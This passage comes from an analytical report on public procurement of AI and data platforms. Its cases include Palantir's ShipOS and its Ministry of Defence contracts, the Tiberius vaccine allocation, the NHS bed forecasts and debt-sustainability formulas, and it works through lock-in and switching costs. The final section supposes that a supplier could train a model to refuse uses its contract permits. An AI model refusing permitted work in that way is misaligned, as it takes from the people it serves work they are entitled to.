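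The department also buys data. FreightWaves' *USDOT signs on as a customer of SONAR’s high frequency freight market*, an announcement on the seller's own news site, says SONAR's market data will help inform regulatory enforcement. The bureau may use FLOW reports only for statistics, so they cannot inform enforcement. A trucking firm that trusts the government's promise about FLOW could still face an inspection prompted partly by a private company's index, and would have to ask SONAR how the index works.

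### Military supply and submarine schedules

The logistics planning tools that the Defense Innovation Unit has ordered from Air Space Intelligence and Watchtower Labs are prototypes. Larger data platforms are already in service, but it is often hard to tell which decisions they influence. Britain's contract notice for Palantir, Find Tender's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement*, describes a three-year agreement from April 2026 worth £240.6m and says the software supports "strategic, tactical and live operational decision making". The ministry therefore expects it to inform strategic choices, but the phrase could describe either a map of fuel stocks or a ranking of which brigade to supply first.

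The same product can also do different jobs in different countries. In the United States, Palantir's Maven Smart System informs targeting, logistics and resource allocation. Australian officials told senators that their forces were running Maven in a closed environment, unconnected to defence networks, and were not using its AI functions, according to iTnews' *Defence says Palantir is "sandboxed" in its environment*.

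In December 2025 the US Navy announced an initial $448m contract to put Palantir's software into public and private shipyards and their suppliers, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* (2025). The system, ShipOS, runs on Palantir's AI product and its general data platform, Foundry. Bloomberg Government's *US Navy Turns to Palantir in Push to Speed Shipbuilding* (2025) described the aim as exposing supply-chain problems in the Virginia and Columbia submarine programmes.

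In DefenseScoop's *How the new Navy-Palantir ‘ShipOS’ partnership is informed by Project Maven*, Palantir's head of naval programmes, Matthew Babin, said the Navy would see which hulls are under construction, which supplies are coming in, and "the lever that I have to pull" to speed up a part. Using that lever involves a strategic choice. If a supplier can deliver one pump this quarter and two submarines need it, somebody has to decide whether a day's delay to a Columbia boat, which will carry nuclear missiles, matters more than a day's delay to a Virginia attack submarine. A scheduling program that only minimised the total days of delay would count the two delays equally.

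Nobody has shown publicly that ShipOS makes this choice. The published results are about speed. The U.S. Navy says that in a pilot at General Dynamics Electric Boat, schedule planning fell from 160 hours of manual work to under 10 minutes. That speed is useful because planners can redo the schedule after every late delivery, but the figure doesn't measure whether the new schedule is better or whether a submarine arrives sooner. *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (Oakley, 2026), a GAO testimony, reports that builders were completing about one Virginia submarine a year in June 2025, half the Navy's goal, and that the first Columbia was at least 18 months late.

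Palantir's pay depends partly on results, through what the Navy calls a shared-savings arrangement. This gives the company a reason to make the software work, but it also makes the choice of measure important. If the contract counted planners' hours, Palantir could earn its share while deliveries stayed as late as before. Oakley's team examined 15 of the Navy's most expensive investments in submarine suppliers and shipyards and found a baseline, a target and evidence of tracking for only a few. Those records do not show how the Navy tracks ShipOS, but it could not fairly calculate a savings payment from records like them.

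Gaps in the Navy's records help to explain why it wants a shared platform. The Navy took several months to give GAO a list of its own submarine investments, partly because the data sat in different systems. It could not produce performance records for one $200m investment because a shipbuilder managed the project. A common system could fix much of this for the Navy and GAO, but a small supplier might still not know how the software ranked its late parts against other suppliers'.

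### The map of Australia's defence industry

The Australian defence department also hired Palantir to map what the country's defence companies can make and how much. Hawkins calls this work an "Industrial Intelligence Capability" in *Sovereignty surrendered*, an opinion piece. He is a parliamentary candidate who opposes the department's dealings with Palantir, so the article is better evidence of the objection than of what the software does.

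Palantir's map of manufacturing capacity could guide decisions about which factories to subsidise and which parts to stockpile, but the results would depend on what counts as capacity. For example, a workshop that could make missile casings after six months of retooling might be counted as a domestic supplier. If it were not, the map might show a gap in supply, which would strengthen the case for buying abroad. It is unclear how the map treats such a company, whether the company could see and correct its entry, or whether any funding decision has relied on the map.

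Hawkins worries mainly that whoever holds the map knows Australia's weak points. He says the department has answered that the data stay on local infrastructure and only vetted Australian staff have access. The Australian Department of Defence's *Palantir Terms of Service* (2026), released under freedom-of-information law, is consistent with that answer because it lists the customer as the host and Australia as the hosting region, but it may belong to a different contract. Either way, local hosting would not help an official find out why the software had classed a workshop as a gap.

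The Australian Department of Defence (2026) released an email in which a commercial officer in its AIC Division said that Palantir had to accept the government's supplier code of conduct before a contract could be signed. The department usually uses "AIC" to mean Australian industry capability, so the email may well concern the mapping work. The officer described the code as "high level principles", which would help an auditor much less than a right to inspect the system.

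Each government body is accountable for the risks of what it buys, including foreign ownership of a supplier, under the security policy set out in an official letter that Digital Rights Watch (2025) published. The department that commissioned the map is therefore responsible for checking it first, though Parliament and the Auditor-General can also ask questions. They would need to distinguish the contract for the map from a separate A$10.4m Palantir contract for the Cyber Warfare Division, listed on the public register, AusTender (2026).

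### Hospital beds during the pandemic

Hospitals short of beds face a similar choice about whom to serve first, but have less time to make it. In March 2020 Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London estimated how many critical-care beds Britain would need under different policies. Its *Report 9* projected that isolating cases, quarantining households and shielding older people would still leave peak demand at least eight times higher than hospitals could handle. Ministers then decided to adopt much stricter measures, and the report influenced that decision.

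Outsiders could check at least part of this work. Programmers criticised the Imperial code when it became public, and Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, then ran it and got results close to those in the report. His test showed that the code did what the team said it did, but couldn't show whether the assumptions about how people mix or how many would need a ventilator were right.

NHS England and Faculty, a British AI company, built an Early Warning System that forecast local Covid admissions and bed needs up to three weeks ahead, using data such as positive tests and calls to the NHS helpline. The NHS deployed the system rather than just testing it in a research pilot, and hospital managers could use the forecasts to decide how many planned operations to postpone. Each forecast gave a range of possible demand, so managers still had to decide how cautious to be.

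Imagine a hospital with 80 beds for Covid patients. The forecast gives a 50% chance that 80 beds will be enough, a 75% chance that 100 will be, and a 90% chance that 120 will be. Each extra bed comes from postponing somebody's operation. Let *S* be the harm of lacking a bed that a Covid patient needs and *E* the harm of keeping one empty. The manager should go on adding beds until the chance that the supply is sufficient reaches

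*S* ÷ (*S* + *E*)

because at that point the expected harm from one more empty bed equals the expected harm from one bed too few.

| How much worse a missing bed is than an empty one | Chance of having enough beds | Extra beds to free |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 0 |
| 3 times as bad | 75% | 20 |
| 9 times as bad | 90% | 40 |

Like the price of a blackout, this ratio is a policy choice, and here it determines whether up to 40 patients keep their operations. If a screen shows only the 90% figure, its designer has in effect set the ratio at nine to one.

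Hospital staff could check the forecasts by waiting three weeks and counting admissions. This test works less well for national projections, because a forecast of high admissions may lead to a lockdown that reduces them. Outsiders could not easily rerun the Early Warning System, which depended on NHS data that the public doesn't have. Campaigners had to threaten legal action in 2020 before the government released its contracts with Faculty and Palantir, which supplied the data platform. Later that year the UK's statistics authority urged ministers to publish the data and assumptions behind the models they cited, after the government had to lower the top of its projected range for admissions and deaths. The later NHS Federated Data Platform also includes tools for planning beds and discharges.

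### How Tiberius divided vaccine doses

In the United States, software went a step further and calculated the allocation itself. Tiberius was a system that Palantir built for the federal health department and the vaccination campaign known as Operation Warp Speed. In late 2020 and early 2021 the government used it to divide scarce Covid vaccine among the states, a few large cities, the territories and several federal agencies. In simplified form, the weekly calculation ran like this:

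1. Federal officials entered the number of doses available for release.
2. They set aside some for federal bodies with their own patients, such as the veterans' health service.
3. The software divided the rest in proportion to the number of adults in each place, using census survey data.
4. It rounded each share to whole shipping trays. A tray of the Pfizer vaccine held 975 doses at first.
5. State officials saw their allocation and decided which hospitals, pharmacies and clinics would receive it.

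In this example, 100 trays, or 97,500 doses, are available for three imaginary states. All three want to give the first doses to health workers and care-home residents, listed in the table as priority people.

| | State X | State Y | State Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 5,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Priority people | 400,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Trays, by adults | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Trays, by priority people | 40 | 40 | 20 |
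| Trays, by adults plus 10 × priority people | 45 | 35 | 20 |

Allocating vaccine by number of adults gives State X enough for 12% of its priority people and State Y enough for only 7%, so a nurse in Y waits longer than a nurse in X. Allocating by number of priority people instead moves 10 trays, or 9,750 doses, from X to Y. The last row is a compromise in which every adult adds 1 to a state's score and each priority person adds another 10. A higher weight for priority people would move still more vaccine from X to Y.

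The population count matters just as much. If the survey missed half a million of State Z's 2.5 million adults, Z received 20 trays under the first rule when it should have received about 24. Natasha Singer reported in the *New York Times* in February 2021 that the survey behind Tiberius could undercount undocumented immigrants and tribal communities. Both groups faced a high risk from the virus, and undercounting them would leave their states with too little vaccine.

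In November 2020 Alex Azar, then health secretary, announced that states would receive vaccine doses in proportion to their adult populations, although federal vaccine advisers were preparing to recommend that health workers and care-home residents go first. Software engineers did not choose this rule. It was defensible because adult counts were available everywhere, whereas states counted their health workers in different ways, and a simple rule let deliveries start quickly. In January 2021 Azar proposed switching to a formula based on how many people over 65 a state had and how fast it used its doses. The dispute was about whom to vaccinate, not about the software, where changing the formula would have been easy.

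The formula was published, so a governor could check the division with a calculator and a census table, but could not check the number of doses available for release. In December 2020 many states learned that their next shipment would be much smaller than the figures they had planned around. General Gustave Perna, who ran the campaign's logistics, apologised and explained that the earlier forecasts had counted doses that were not yet ready for release.

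### Government borrowing

Finance ministries have used published formulas for longer than health departments have. Once a government has decided how much to borrow, its debt office chooses how to borrow it. Short-term loans are usually cheaper, but the government has to replace them soon, perhaps at a much higher interest rate. Long-term bonds usually cost more but fix the rate for years.

Say that a country must borrow £100bn. Long-term bonds cost 4.5% a year. Short-term loans should cost 3.5%, but in a bad year, which economists expect once in 20 years, they would cost 7%. If *s* is the share borrowed short-term, the yearly interest in billions of pounds is

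expected cost = 4.5 − *s*

bad-year cost = 4.5 + 2.5*s*

If the finance minister will accept interest of up to £5.5bn in a bad year, the office can borrow 40% short-term and expects to pay £4.1bn. With a limit of £5bn, it can borrow only 20% short-term and expects to pay £4.3bn. The stricter limit is a kind of insurance that costs £200m a year. The share it can borrow short-term also depends on how it defines a bad year. If the office prepares for the worst year in 100 and thinks short-term rates could then reach 9%, the £5.5bn limit allows only about 22% in short-term loans.

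The IMF and the World Bank publish a free spreadsheet tool for comparing borrowing strategies. A debt office runs the tool with its own forecasts, and the minister approves the strategy. A parliamentary researcher with the same inputs could repeat the analysis, but some debt offices don't publish them in enough detail.

The IMF's published method for assessing debt sustainability, or whether a government can keep paying its debts, can affect the terms on which a country borrows. For low-income countries, the framework that took effect in 2018 first scores how much debt a country can carry. The score combines the country's growth, foreign reserves, remittances and world growth with the World Bank's rating of its policies and institutions. Capacity is classed as strong if the score is above 3.05, weak if it is below 2.69, and medium otherwise. The framework then compares the country's debt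 ratios with the thresholds for its class. For the present value of external debt, the thresholds are 30% of GDP for weak capacity, 40% for medium and 55% for strong.

A country with external debt of 45% of GDP and a score of 2.96 has medium capacity, so its debt is above the threshold. If the World Bank raised its policy rating by 0.3 points, the score would rise by 0.385 × 0.3, or about 0.12, to 3.08. The country would then have strong capacity and its debt would be well below the threshold for that category, although it would owe the same amount. In practice, IMF and World Bank staff look at several ratios over many years, test the country against shocks, and can use their judgement to depart from the mechanical result. The final risk rating helps determine how much the country may borrow under an IMF programme and whether the World Bank offers it grants or loans.

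A finance minister who disagrees with the score can at least see which number to dispute. The country's own economists can recalculate the score, challenge the growth forecast and show how a different forecast would change the result. Changing the method is much harder, because the IMF and the World Bank control it and the borrowing country has little say.

BlackRock's Aladdin is a commercial system that investment managers use to keep their portfolio records and estimate how much they could lose if interest rates or prices changed. In 2020 the *Financial Times* reported that just a third of Aladdin's clients had $21.6 trillion of assets on the platform, and that Japan's government pension fund was among the users. Clients can see results for their own portfolios and compare them with another vendor's, but outsiders can't inspect the code or rerun the calculations.

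The IMF framework works mainly with yearly figures for a whole country, whereas Aladdin values individual bonds and can update its estimates daily, so neither can directly replace the other. A debt office that bought software like Aladdin would want to know how the supplier estimated the bad year in the example above, since that estimate determines how much short-term debt the office can have. BlackRock also manages funds that buy government bonds, so a debt office using Aladdin would need to keep its borrowing plans from the people who run those funds.

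It is unclear whether any debt office uses Aladdin to choose its mix of borrowing, or whether any debt office or finance ministry let a machine-learning system make that choice in 2025 or 2026. Staff may well use AI to summarise market news or forecast tax receipts, and those forecasts could influence how much the government borrows. But there is no established case of AI setting the limit on interest payments in a bad year or choosing between short and long bonds.

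### How far the choices have moved

Models had the most effect in health, because of the vaccine allocation software Tiberius. Its calculation became the allocation unless an official stepped in, so it affected when people received vaccine. However, an elected government's appointee had openly chosen the rule, and the software only applied it. The NHS forecasts had less effect, since managers still had to decide how many operations to postpone.

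Public debt comes second. The IMF's thresholds shape what poor countries can borrow, so a small change in a country's score can matter. But that power belongs to the IMF and the World Bank, which publish their method, and it depends little on AI or a software supplier.

Freight and supply rank last on present evidence, though their place is the least certain in the ranking. FLOW informs companies and has no visible influence on federal strategy. ShipOS and the Australian map are much closer to strategic choices, but most public information about them comes from the seller, the buyer or a political opponent. ShipOS could move up the ranking quickly if Navy officials began to accept its schedules without asking which submarine the software had put first. The Navy could check whether this was happening by recording each case in which two submarines needed the same part, what the software recommended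 and who approved it.

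## Choosing how to award the contract, and how lock-in begins

The best time for a navy to demand records of that kind is before it signs the contract, while the supplier could still lose the work to a competitor. Some ways of awarding a contract keep rival companies competing until the signing. Under others, the buyer never invites rivals, or invites them only after one supplier's software is in daily use.

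### Routes to a contract

Governments often combine several routes. A ministry might accept a free pilot, then make a direct award through an enterprise agreement, which covers a supplier's products across a whole organisation.

| Route | What speaks for it | Scrutiny it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Rival bids show what else exists and at what price | Very little, though the process is slow |
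| Framework, in which offices order from a list of approved suppliers | Quick orders on terms that a central buyer has already checked | Public advertising of each order, and usually any negotiation of its terms |
| Enterprise agreement | Bulk discounts, shared data, one set of security checks | A separate competition for each later use |
| Direct award | Continuity, and speed in an emergency | Any rival bid that could test the price, or the claim that there is no alternative |
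| Prototype agreement | Staff can try the software before the government commits to it | The standard procurement rules, and sometimes a competition for the production contract |
| Free or cheap pilot | Little public money at risk | The checks that apply only above a certain contract value |

A £1 pilot falls below the value at which a British department must advertise a contract. That threshold was apparently £138,760 in 2022, according to *Land and Expand* by the former government procurement lawyer David Allen Green (2026). But a pilot can also be paid and open to competition. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority held an open competition for a three-month trial of software to analyse its intelligence on financial crime. Palantir won, reportedly at more than £30,000 a week. Nation.Cymru's *Palantir to access UK data after winning financial regulator contract* reported that the regulator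 keeps the intellectual property and the encryption keys for its most sensitive data, and that Palantir must destroy the data when the contract ends.

Frameworks save a small office from drafting its own contract. Palantir, for example, offers its platform through the British government's Digital Marketplace, a catalogue of cloud services. Its entry describes the training and support a buyer can order. But the central buyer may not have had planning software in mind when it negotiated the terms.

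In *Buying Blind*, Jessica Tillipman makes a broader version of this complaint about the United States. She argues that the government buys AI through routes that systematically limit its power to negotiate protections such as audit rights and safeguards against lock-in. She explains in Washington Technology that vendors often want extra payment for rights beyond their usual commercial terms, and that agencies tend to avoid the slower Part 15 process when they buy AI.

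The subtitle of *Buying Blind* links this loss of oversight to the risk of corruption. One reason to expect such a link is that a direct award has no losing bidders, who would have a motive to complain about a rigged specification and enough technical knowledge to recognise one.

Prototype agreements can keep several companies involved. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200m each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. An agency that has tried models from four suppliers has more bargaining power than an agency that has tried only one supplier's, if it keeps using models from at least two of them.

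### What a supplier gains from a cheap pilot

Suppose a ministry has finished a pilot of a planning system and now wants five years of service. A rival would charge £8m a year, and switching to the rival would cost £20m once. To keep the example simple, assume that both systems are equally good and that either company would spend £8m a year on providing the service. If *p* is the incumbent's annual price, the ministry compares

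cost of leaving = 5 × £8m + £20m = £60m

cost of staying = 5 × *p*

The two are equal when *p* is £12m, so the incumbent can charge up to £12m a year and keep the customer. At that price it earns £20m more than its costs over the five years, so it gains overall if it wins the pilot at any loss smaller than £20m. The ministry has good reason to stay at, say, £11.5m a year, because leaving would cost it more.

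Competition for the pilot can remove the supplier's gain. If several equally capable companies bid for the same £20m, one offers to lose £5m on the pilot, another offers £10m, and the bidding continues until the winner gives up nearly all of the £20m in advance. The ministry still overpays later, but it has already received nearly all of that money as a discount on the pilot.

Bidding won't push the discount that far if the pilot is small. A supplier can't discount a pilot that costs £2m to run by more than £2m unless it pays the ministry to take it, so a supplier that offers the pilot free still keeps £18m of the later gain. The ministry also recovers little if the bidders differ greatly in size. If the second-strongest company can afford to lose only £5m, the strongest can win by losing slightly more and keep almost £15m. If no other company may bid, the supplier has no reason to discount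 the pilot more than it must to get approval.

Competition also makes bidders give back only the gains they foresee. Suppose far more staff and data move onto the system than anyone planned, and by the end of the pilot it would cost £40m to switch. The incumbent can then charge £16m a year and collect an extra £40m, but even fierce competition would have returned only the £20m that bidders expected. The discount may also go to the wrong people, because an innovation office that gets a free pilot this year seldom has to pay for the full service three years later.

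A ministry can protect itself by asking every company that bids for the pilot to fix the annual price of the later service. The winner then couldn't charge £12m for the service it had offered at £8m, though it could still charge extra for changes. Alternatively, the ministry can reduce the cost of switching. If a second pilot with another company, or a tested way to export the applications, cut that cost from £20m to £8m, the incumbent could charge at most £9.6m a year. The ministry would save up to £12m over five years, so it could sensibly spend several million on the second pilot.

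Real suppliers may charge less than the maximum because they want a good reputation or the customer's next contract, and an incumbent may be better at the job than its rival. A high price after a cheap pilot therefore doesn't prove exploitation. Still, in 2023 the British government's chief commercial officer, Gareth Rhys Williams, said that free or nominally priced offers made to gain a commercial foothold were contrary to the principles of public procurement. The campaigner Martha Dark quotes him in *Palantir’s UK Troubles Expose the Limits of 'Free' Tech Deals* (2026), which lists Palantir's £1 pandemic contract with the NHS and its initially free work on the Homes for Ukraine scheme.

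### The Ministry of Defence and Palantir

Britain's Ministry of Defence paid for its first enterprise agreement with Palantir, so the lock-in there did not begin with a free offer. The ministry awarded the three-year agreement, worth £75.2m, in 2022 without advertising it. Green reads the rules probably in force as allowing this only if no reasonable alternative existed and the ministry had not artificially narrowed its requirements. He points out that without an advertisement, nobody will know whether another company could have met those requirements. In its announcement, Palantir presented the deal as a step towards the ministry's goals for 2030, although the contract would run out in 2025.

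A buyer that expects to need a service for longer than its contract lasts has to prepare for the next competition. The 2022 contract listed an exit management plan as Schedule 17, but the government published the contract without its schedules. Green infers from later events that any plan was too weak to make a competition possible. That is reasonable, but the ministry could have had a workable plan and decided that using it wasn't worth the disruption. An auditor could find out which explanation is right by reading Schedule 17.

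On 17 December 2025 the ministry announced that it intended to give Palantir a follow-on agreement worth £240.6m, again without competition. It published the award notice 14 minutes later, according to the official record (Cabinet Office, 2026). The standstill period, in which a rival can object before a contract begins, ran over Christmas and ended on 30 December, the day the ministry signed. The agreement runs until March 2029, and the ministry expects it to inform strategic decisions as well as live operations.

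The ministry relied on two grounds in Schedule 5 of the Procurement Act 2023, as UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award* reported:

- Paragraph 6 applies when, for technical reasons, only one supplier can do the work and there is no reasonable alternative.
- Paragraph 7 applies when a buyer extends or partly replaces an existing service, and a different supplier's product would be so incompatible that it caused disproportionate technical difficulties.

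The ministry argued in its notice that only Palantir could license and fully support the architecture already in use. Another supplier would have to rebuild it and get it reaccredited at the necessary security levels, and the ministry would have to retrain its staff. Switching would also disrupt current military operations and planning.

These are switching costs, like the £20m in the invented example, and paragraph 7 makes them a legal reason not to hold a competition. A department that fails to plan its exit from a first contract can therefore more easily justify awarding the second one directly. The exception has a sensible purpose, because an army should not have to replace a working system during an operation to satisfy a procurement rule. But "disproportionate" implies a comparison, so an auditor could ask for the ministry's estimate of each cost and the date when officials last tested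 the estimate against a rival's proposal.

The price is hard to judge from the published figures. The contract's published value rose from about £25m a year to about £80m, and the ministry's notices did not explain why. If both contracts covered the same work, and a rival had offered to do it at the 2022 price, the renewal would have made financial sense only if switching cost at least £165m. But the work has probably grown, and the 2022 figure understates what the ministry was already paying. According to a *Financial Times* analysis relayed by Delo.ua's *UK Ministry of Defence secretly paid Palantir $240m more than official reports*, the ministry paid Palantir £282m in the decade to March 2026, although its published contracts came to only £95.9m. More than 80% of the money went on deals awarded without competition. At least one secret contract accounts for part of the gap, and the new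 agreement may include work that the ministry used to buy separately. The ministry replied that it records all its spending in official registers but lawfully withholds some details to protect defence capabilities.

Every three months the ministry will measure the platform's availability, how quickly Palantir responds to faults, whether it meets particular programmes' requirements, and whether it keeps promises on matters such as jobs and training. The programme requirements might include the quality of the software's recommendations. The published measures don't include how easily the ministry could move an application to another supplier.

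MPs pressed this point in a Commons debate on 10 February 2026, which Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026) reproduces. Lauren Sullivan, a Labour MP, asked whether the ministry had an exit strategy. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness, said the ministry took lock-in "very seriously", that its data stayed in the United Kingdom under its own control, and that Palantir could change nothing without the ministry's consent. When the Liberal Democrat Martin Wrigley asked again, Pollard said the ministry kept all its contracts under review and wanted more companies to offer AI services. Owning the data would help the ministry leave, but it would still have to rebuild the architecture, get it reaccredited and retrain its staff, which are the costs it had listed in its own notice.

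Pollard also cited Palantir's promises in a September 2025 partnership agreement, including £1.5bn of investment in Britain and a European defence headquarters in London. The government had advertised the investment in *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*. If Palantir keeps its promises, the country recovers some of what it pays, but the money does not return to the defence budget. Green presumes that the investment could not lawfully have counted in Palantir's favour, since a buyer should not award a contract in return for money spent elsewhere.

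### The missing contract and the software review

The Procurement Act gives a department 90 days to publish a contract like this one, or to state that it is withholding the text for security or commercial reasons. The ministry did neither, and wrote in its notice that it could supply a redacted copy on request, "in line with the Procurement Act 2023". Amin (2026) reported in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*, an article for the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale, that the Act contains no such provision. An official told the newsletter that the omission was an "admin error". In early November the ministry promised to publish a redacted copy "imminently", but it had not done so by 12 November, more than six months after the deadline.

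The explanation may be true. Amin cites research by the campaign group Transparency International, which found that three in ten contracts signed under the Act were still unpublished. But the delay means MPs cannot check whether the second agreement has a better exit plan than the first or gives the ministry a right to audit.

MPs had also asked who influenced the award. Palantir was a client of Peter Mandelson's lobbying firm, Global Counsel. As ambassador to Washington, Mandelson attended a meeting between the prime minister and Palantir in February 2025. Pollard told the Commons that Mandelson had no influence and that the Defence Secretary alone made the decision. openDemocracy's *The great Ministry of Defence to Palantir pipeline* (2026) found that Palantir hired four former ministry officials in 2025. One of them, Barnaby Kistruck, left his post as director of industrial strategy, prosperity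 and exports on 31 August and joined the company nine days later. Pollard said that officials who move to contractors must meet certain obligations. The meeting and the appointments don't establish that anybody acted improperly, but a competition would have left scored bids that the ministry could use to defend its choice.

In October 2026 the same newsletter revealed that Palantir had led a review of how the ministry buys software. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, reconstruct the sequence from documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The ministry had set up a council in June 2025 to discuss policy with its main suppliers. In September it asked Palantir and five other council members how it could buy software faster. In February 2026 Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir in Britain, presented the answer to Pollard and senior procurement officials in a 23-page report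 called "The Need for Speed".

The report contained 35 recommendations. It criticised "too much paperwork" and proposed scrutinising investments less closely and giving less senior officials more power to approve deals. It also called for the ministry to be able to "scale proven contracts without new competitions". The ministry responded largely favourably. Its director general for commerce and industry promised to take each recommendation forward and report back, and by May 2026 had recorded "significant progress". The ministry had rejected only one recommendation outright.

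The ministry justified the December award under existing law two months before Mosley presented the report, so the review can't explain that award. But the review could matter a great deal for the next one. In the invented example, a rule that let officials expand a successful pilot without inviting other bids would leave the supplier with most of its £20m, unless the ministry had already made companies compete on the price of the full service.

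Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption accepts that defence procurement has to become faster, but told the newsletter that some of the proposals could favour established suppliers over newcomers. She thinks the ministry should have asked independent experts. The ministry had good reason to interview suppliers, who know which forms waste their time, but it could still have given the drafting to someone with no commercial interest in the result. It could also have published the report so that companies outside the council could respond.

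### The grid operator and London's police

In August 2026 Britain's state-owned electricity system operator, NESO, similarly awarded Palantir £21.2m without a competition, on the ground that competition was absent for technical reasons. Delo.ua, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the award extended existing arrangements and that NESO sought no alternative offers. NESO's reported reason is that its critical processes now rely too heavily on Palantir's software for it to run a competition.

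That reason comes from other outlets' summaries of the *Financial Times*, so it is weaker evidence than the Ministry of Defence's published notice. If it is accurate, NESO considers even inviting bids too risky, which goes further than the ministry's description of a change of supplier as costly and disruptive. A buyer can hold a competition, find every rival too expensive or too dangerous, and stay with its current supplier on better terms. It is unclear which of NESO's processes depend on the software. If they include planning where to reinforce the network, the settings discussed earlier, such as the value of lost load, could be inside a system that NESO feels unable to put out to tender. If the software mostly handles maintenance records, the dependence is a commercial problem and much less of a strategic one.

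London's police nearly made another large award without competition. In May 2026 the mayor, Sadiq Khan, blocked a £50m contract between the Metropolitan Police and Palantir. According to Dark, the mayor's policing office had found that the force broke procurement rules. Dark also says that the force gave no other vendor a chance to bid. Its previous agreement with Palantir had cost less than £500,000. The new contract was presumably for a much wider service, so Dark's description of the difference as a hundredfold mark-up is probably unfair. Mosley accused Khan of "putting politics over public safety".

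The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* reported that Palantir had begun legal action. The two sides have since reportedly settled, and the force is to hold an open tender in which Palantir may bid. The company could still win on merit, and its experience from the earlier agreement will help. Unlike in the defence award, somebody outside the buying office had the power to refuse the contract before it was signed. Defence ministers answered questions in Parliament only after they had signed theirs.

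### American agreements for whole departments

In the summer of 2025 the US Army announced an enterprise agreement with Palantir that combined 75 existing contracts. The Army can spend up to $10bn under it over ten years, but may spend much less. It had been buying Palantir's software many times over, sometimes through resellers that added their own fees, so a single agreement with bulk discounts was attractive.

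The Department of Homeland Security has a five-year purchasing agreement with Palantir worth up to $1bn. Its agencies can order the company's platforms at pre-agreed prices without separate competitions, according to TechRadar's *Palantir awarded $1 billion DHS contract for AI and data analytics rollout*, which relays a report by *Wired*. The expected uses include logistics, emergency planning and investigations. An agency responding to a hurricane could deploy the software quickly and combine its data with that of a sister agency already using it.

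Such an agreement gives the department its greatest bargaining power at the start, when it can offer the supplier many users at once, but power then shifts to the supplier. Suppose ten offices adopt a platform separately and each could leave at a cost of £2m. Once they share data and build applications that depend on one another, any office that leaves disrupts the other nine, and the department may only be able to move all ten together. The department should settle export formats and audit rights in the main agreement, because an office placing a small order later will have little chance of getting them.

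The size of these agreements can also make oversight harder. A legislature may notice a $1bn agreement but miss an order under it, perhaps for a few million, that starts a planning office using the software to rank its priorities. A department could deal with this by reporting every order that supports a strategic choice, whatever its cost.

### The buyers' case

Officials who prefer a direct award can argue that competitions are too slow. Large defence purchases used to take the Ministry of Defence 6.5 years on average, and a competition that long could outlast several generations of AI models. Pollard argued that operations in Ukraine had shown the value of faster decisions, and that the armed forces used Palantir's tools every day. In a written answer published by Parallel Parliament in March 2026, he defended the award as a way to keep critical capabilities running.

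Compatibility with allies also has military value. The ministry wants its software to work with the Palantir systems that NATO and other countries use, so that a British planner and an allied one can see the same fuel stocks without exporting files. Each ally that chooses Palantir increases this advantage, but also makes it harder for all of them to leave. Allies could get much of the same benefit from a common data format that any supplier could use, but agreeing on one might take years, which is too long for a commander who needs to share a plan this month.

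The risk of failure during a switch can outweigh the expense of switching. If the ministry that would pay £20m to switch also faces a 10% chance of disrupting an operation and causing £100m of harm, its expected cost of switching rises by £10m to £30m. This gives the ministry a stronger reason to stay and lets the incumbent charge £14m a year instead of £12m. An honest estimate of the risk therefore supports both the official who wants to renew and the critic who says the supplier has too much power.

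The buyers' case doesn't justify leaving the cost of switching untested for a whole contract. A commentator for the defence think tank RUSI described the usual result in RUSI's *Times Radio* (2026), which is that departments create dependencies and basically have to renew the contract when it ends. The Ministry of Defence could pay a rival to rebuild one planning application on a copy of its data, and record how long the work took and what broke. This would cost far less than a full competition and give officials an estimate of the switching cost that didn't come from the incumbent.

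The health department expects to take about 18 months to procure a replacement for its own Palantir contract, which ends in the same month as the defence agreement. On that timetable, the Ministry of Defence would have to open a competition by autumn 2027 to choose a new supplier by March 2029, and earlier still to leave time for rebuilding and reaccreditation.

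## Deciding who may limit, change or withdraw the system

Until a ministry has replaced its supplier, it depends on the one it has, and the contract affects how far that supplier can interfere. Suppose the defence ministry in the depot example bought its siting model for "logistics planning". War breaks out, and staff notice that the calculation that ranks places for a friendly depot can also rank enemy depots by how badly their loss would hurt. The supplier calls this targeting and objects. The ministry calls it logistics. The contract has to settle:

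1. who sets the permitted uses
2. who decides whether a particular use is one of them
3. who can change the model, and whether the ministry can refuse a change
4. who can switch the system off or withdraw it
5. whether the system keeps running during a dispute, and who resolves the dispute.

A supplier may hold only some of these powers. If it sets the permitted uses but can't see what staff type, it has to trust staff to keep to them. If the contract allows target lists but the supplier trains the next version to refuse to produce them, the ministry loses that use without any change to the contract. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disputed all these powers, and the records of their court cases show which ones each side held in practice.

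### Claude and the Maven Smart System

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200m. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon had used dedicated versions called Claude Gov. Under the terms described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence users could analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with Claude, but Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. After vetting the company for 18 months, the Pentagon's security agency cleared it for top-secret work while those prohibitions were in force.

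Claude also reached the military through Palantir's Maven Smart System. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces the system to Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to find targets and produce other battlefield intelligence with commercial AI. Google was the main industry partner until it withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir took over the work. The resulting platform collects data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and uses AI to recommend what to strike. American forces have used it for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the United States and its allies.

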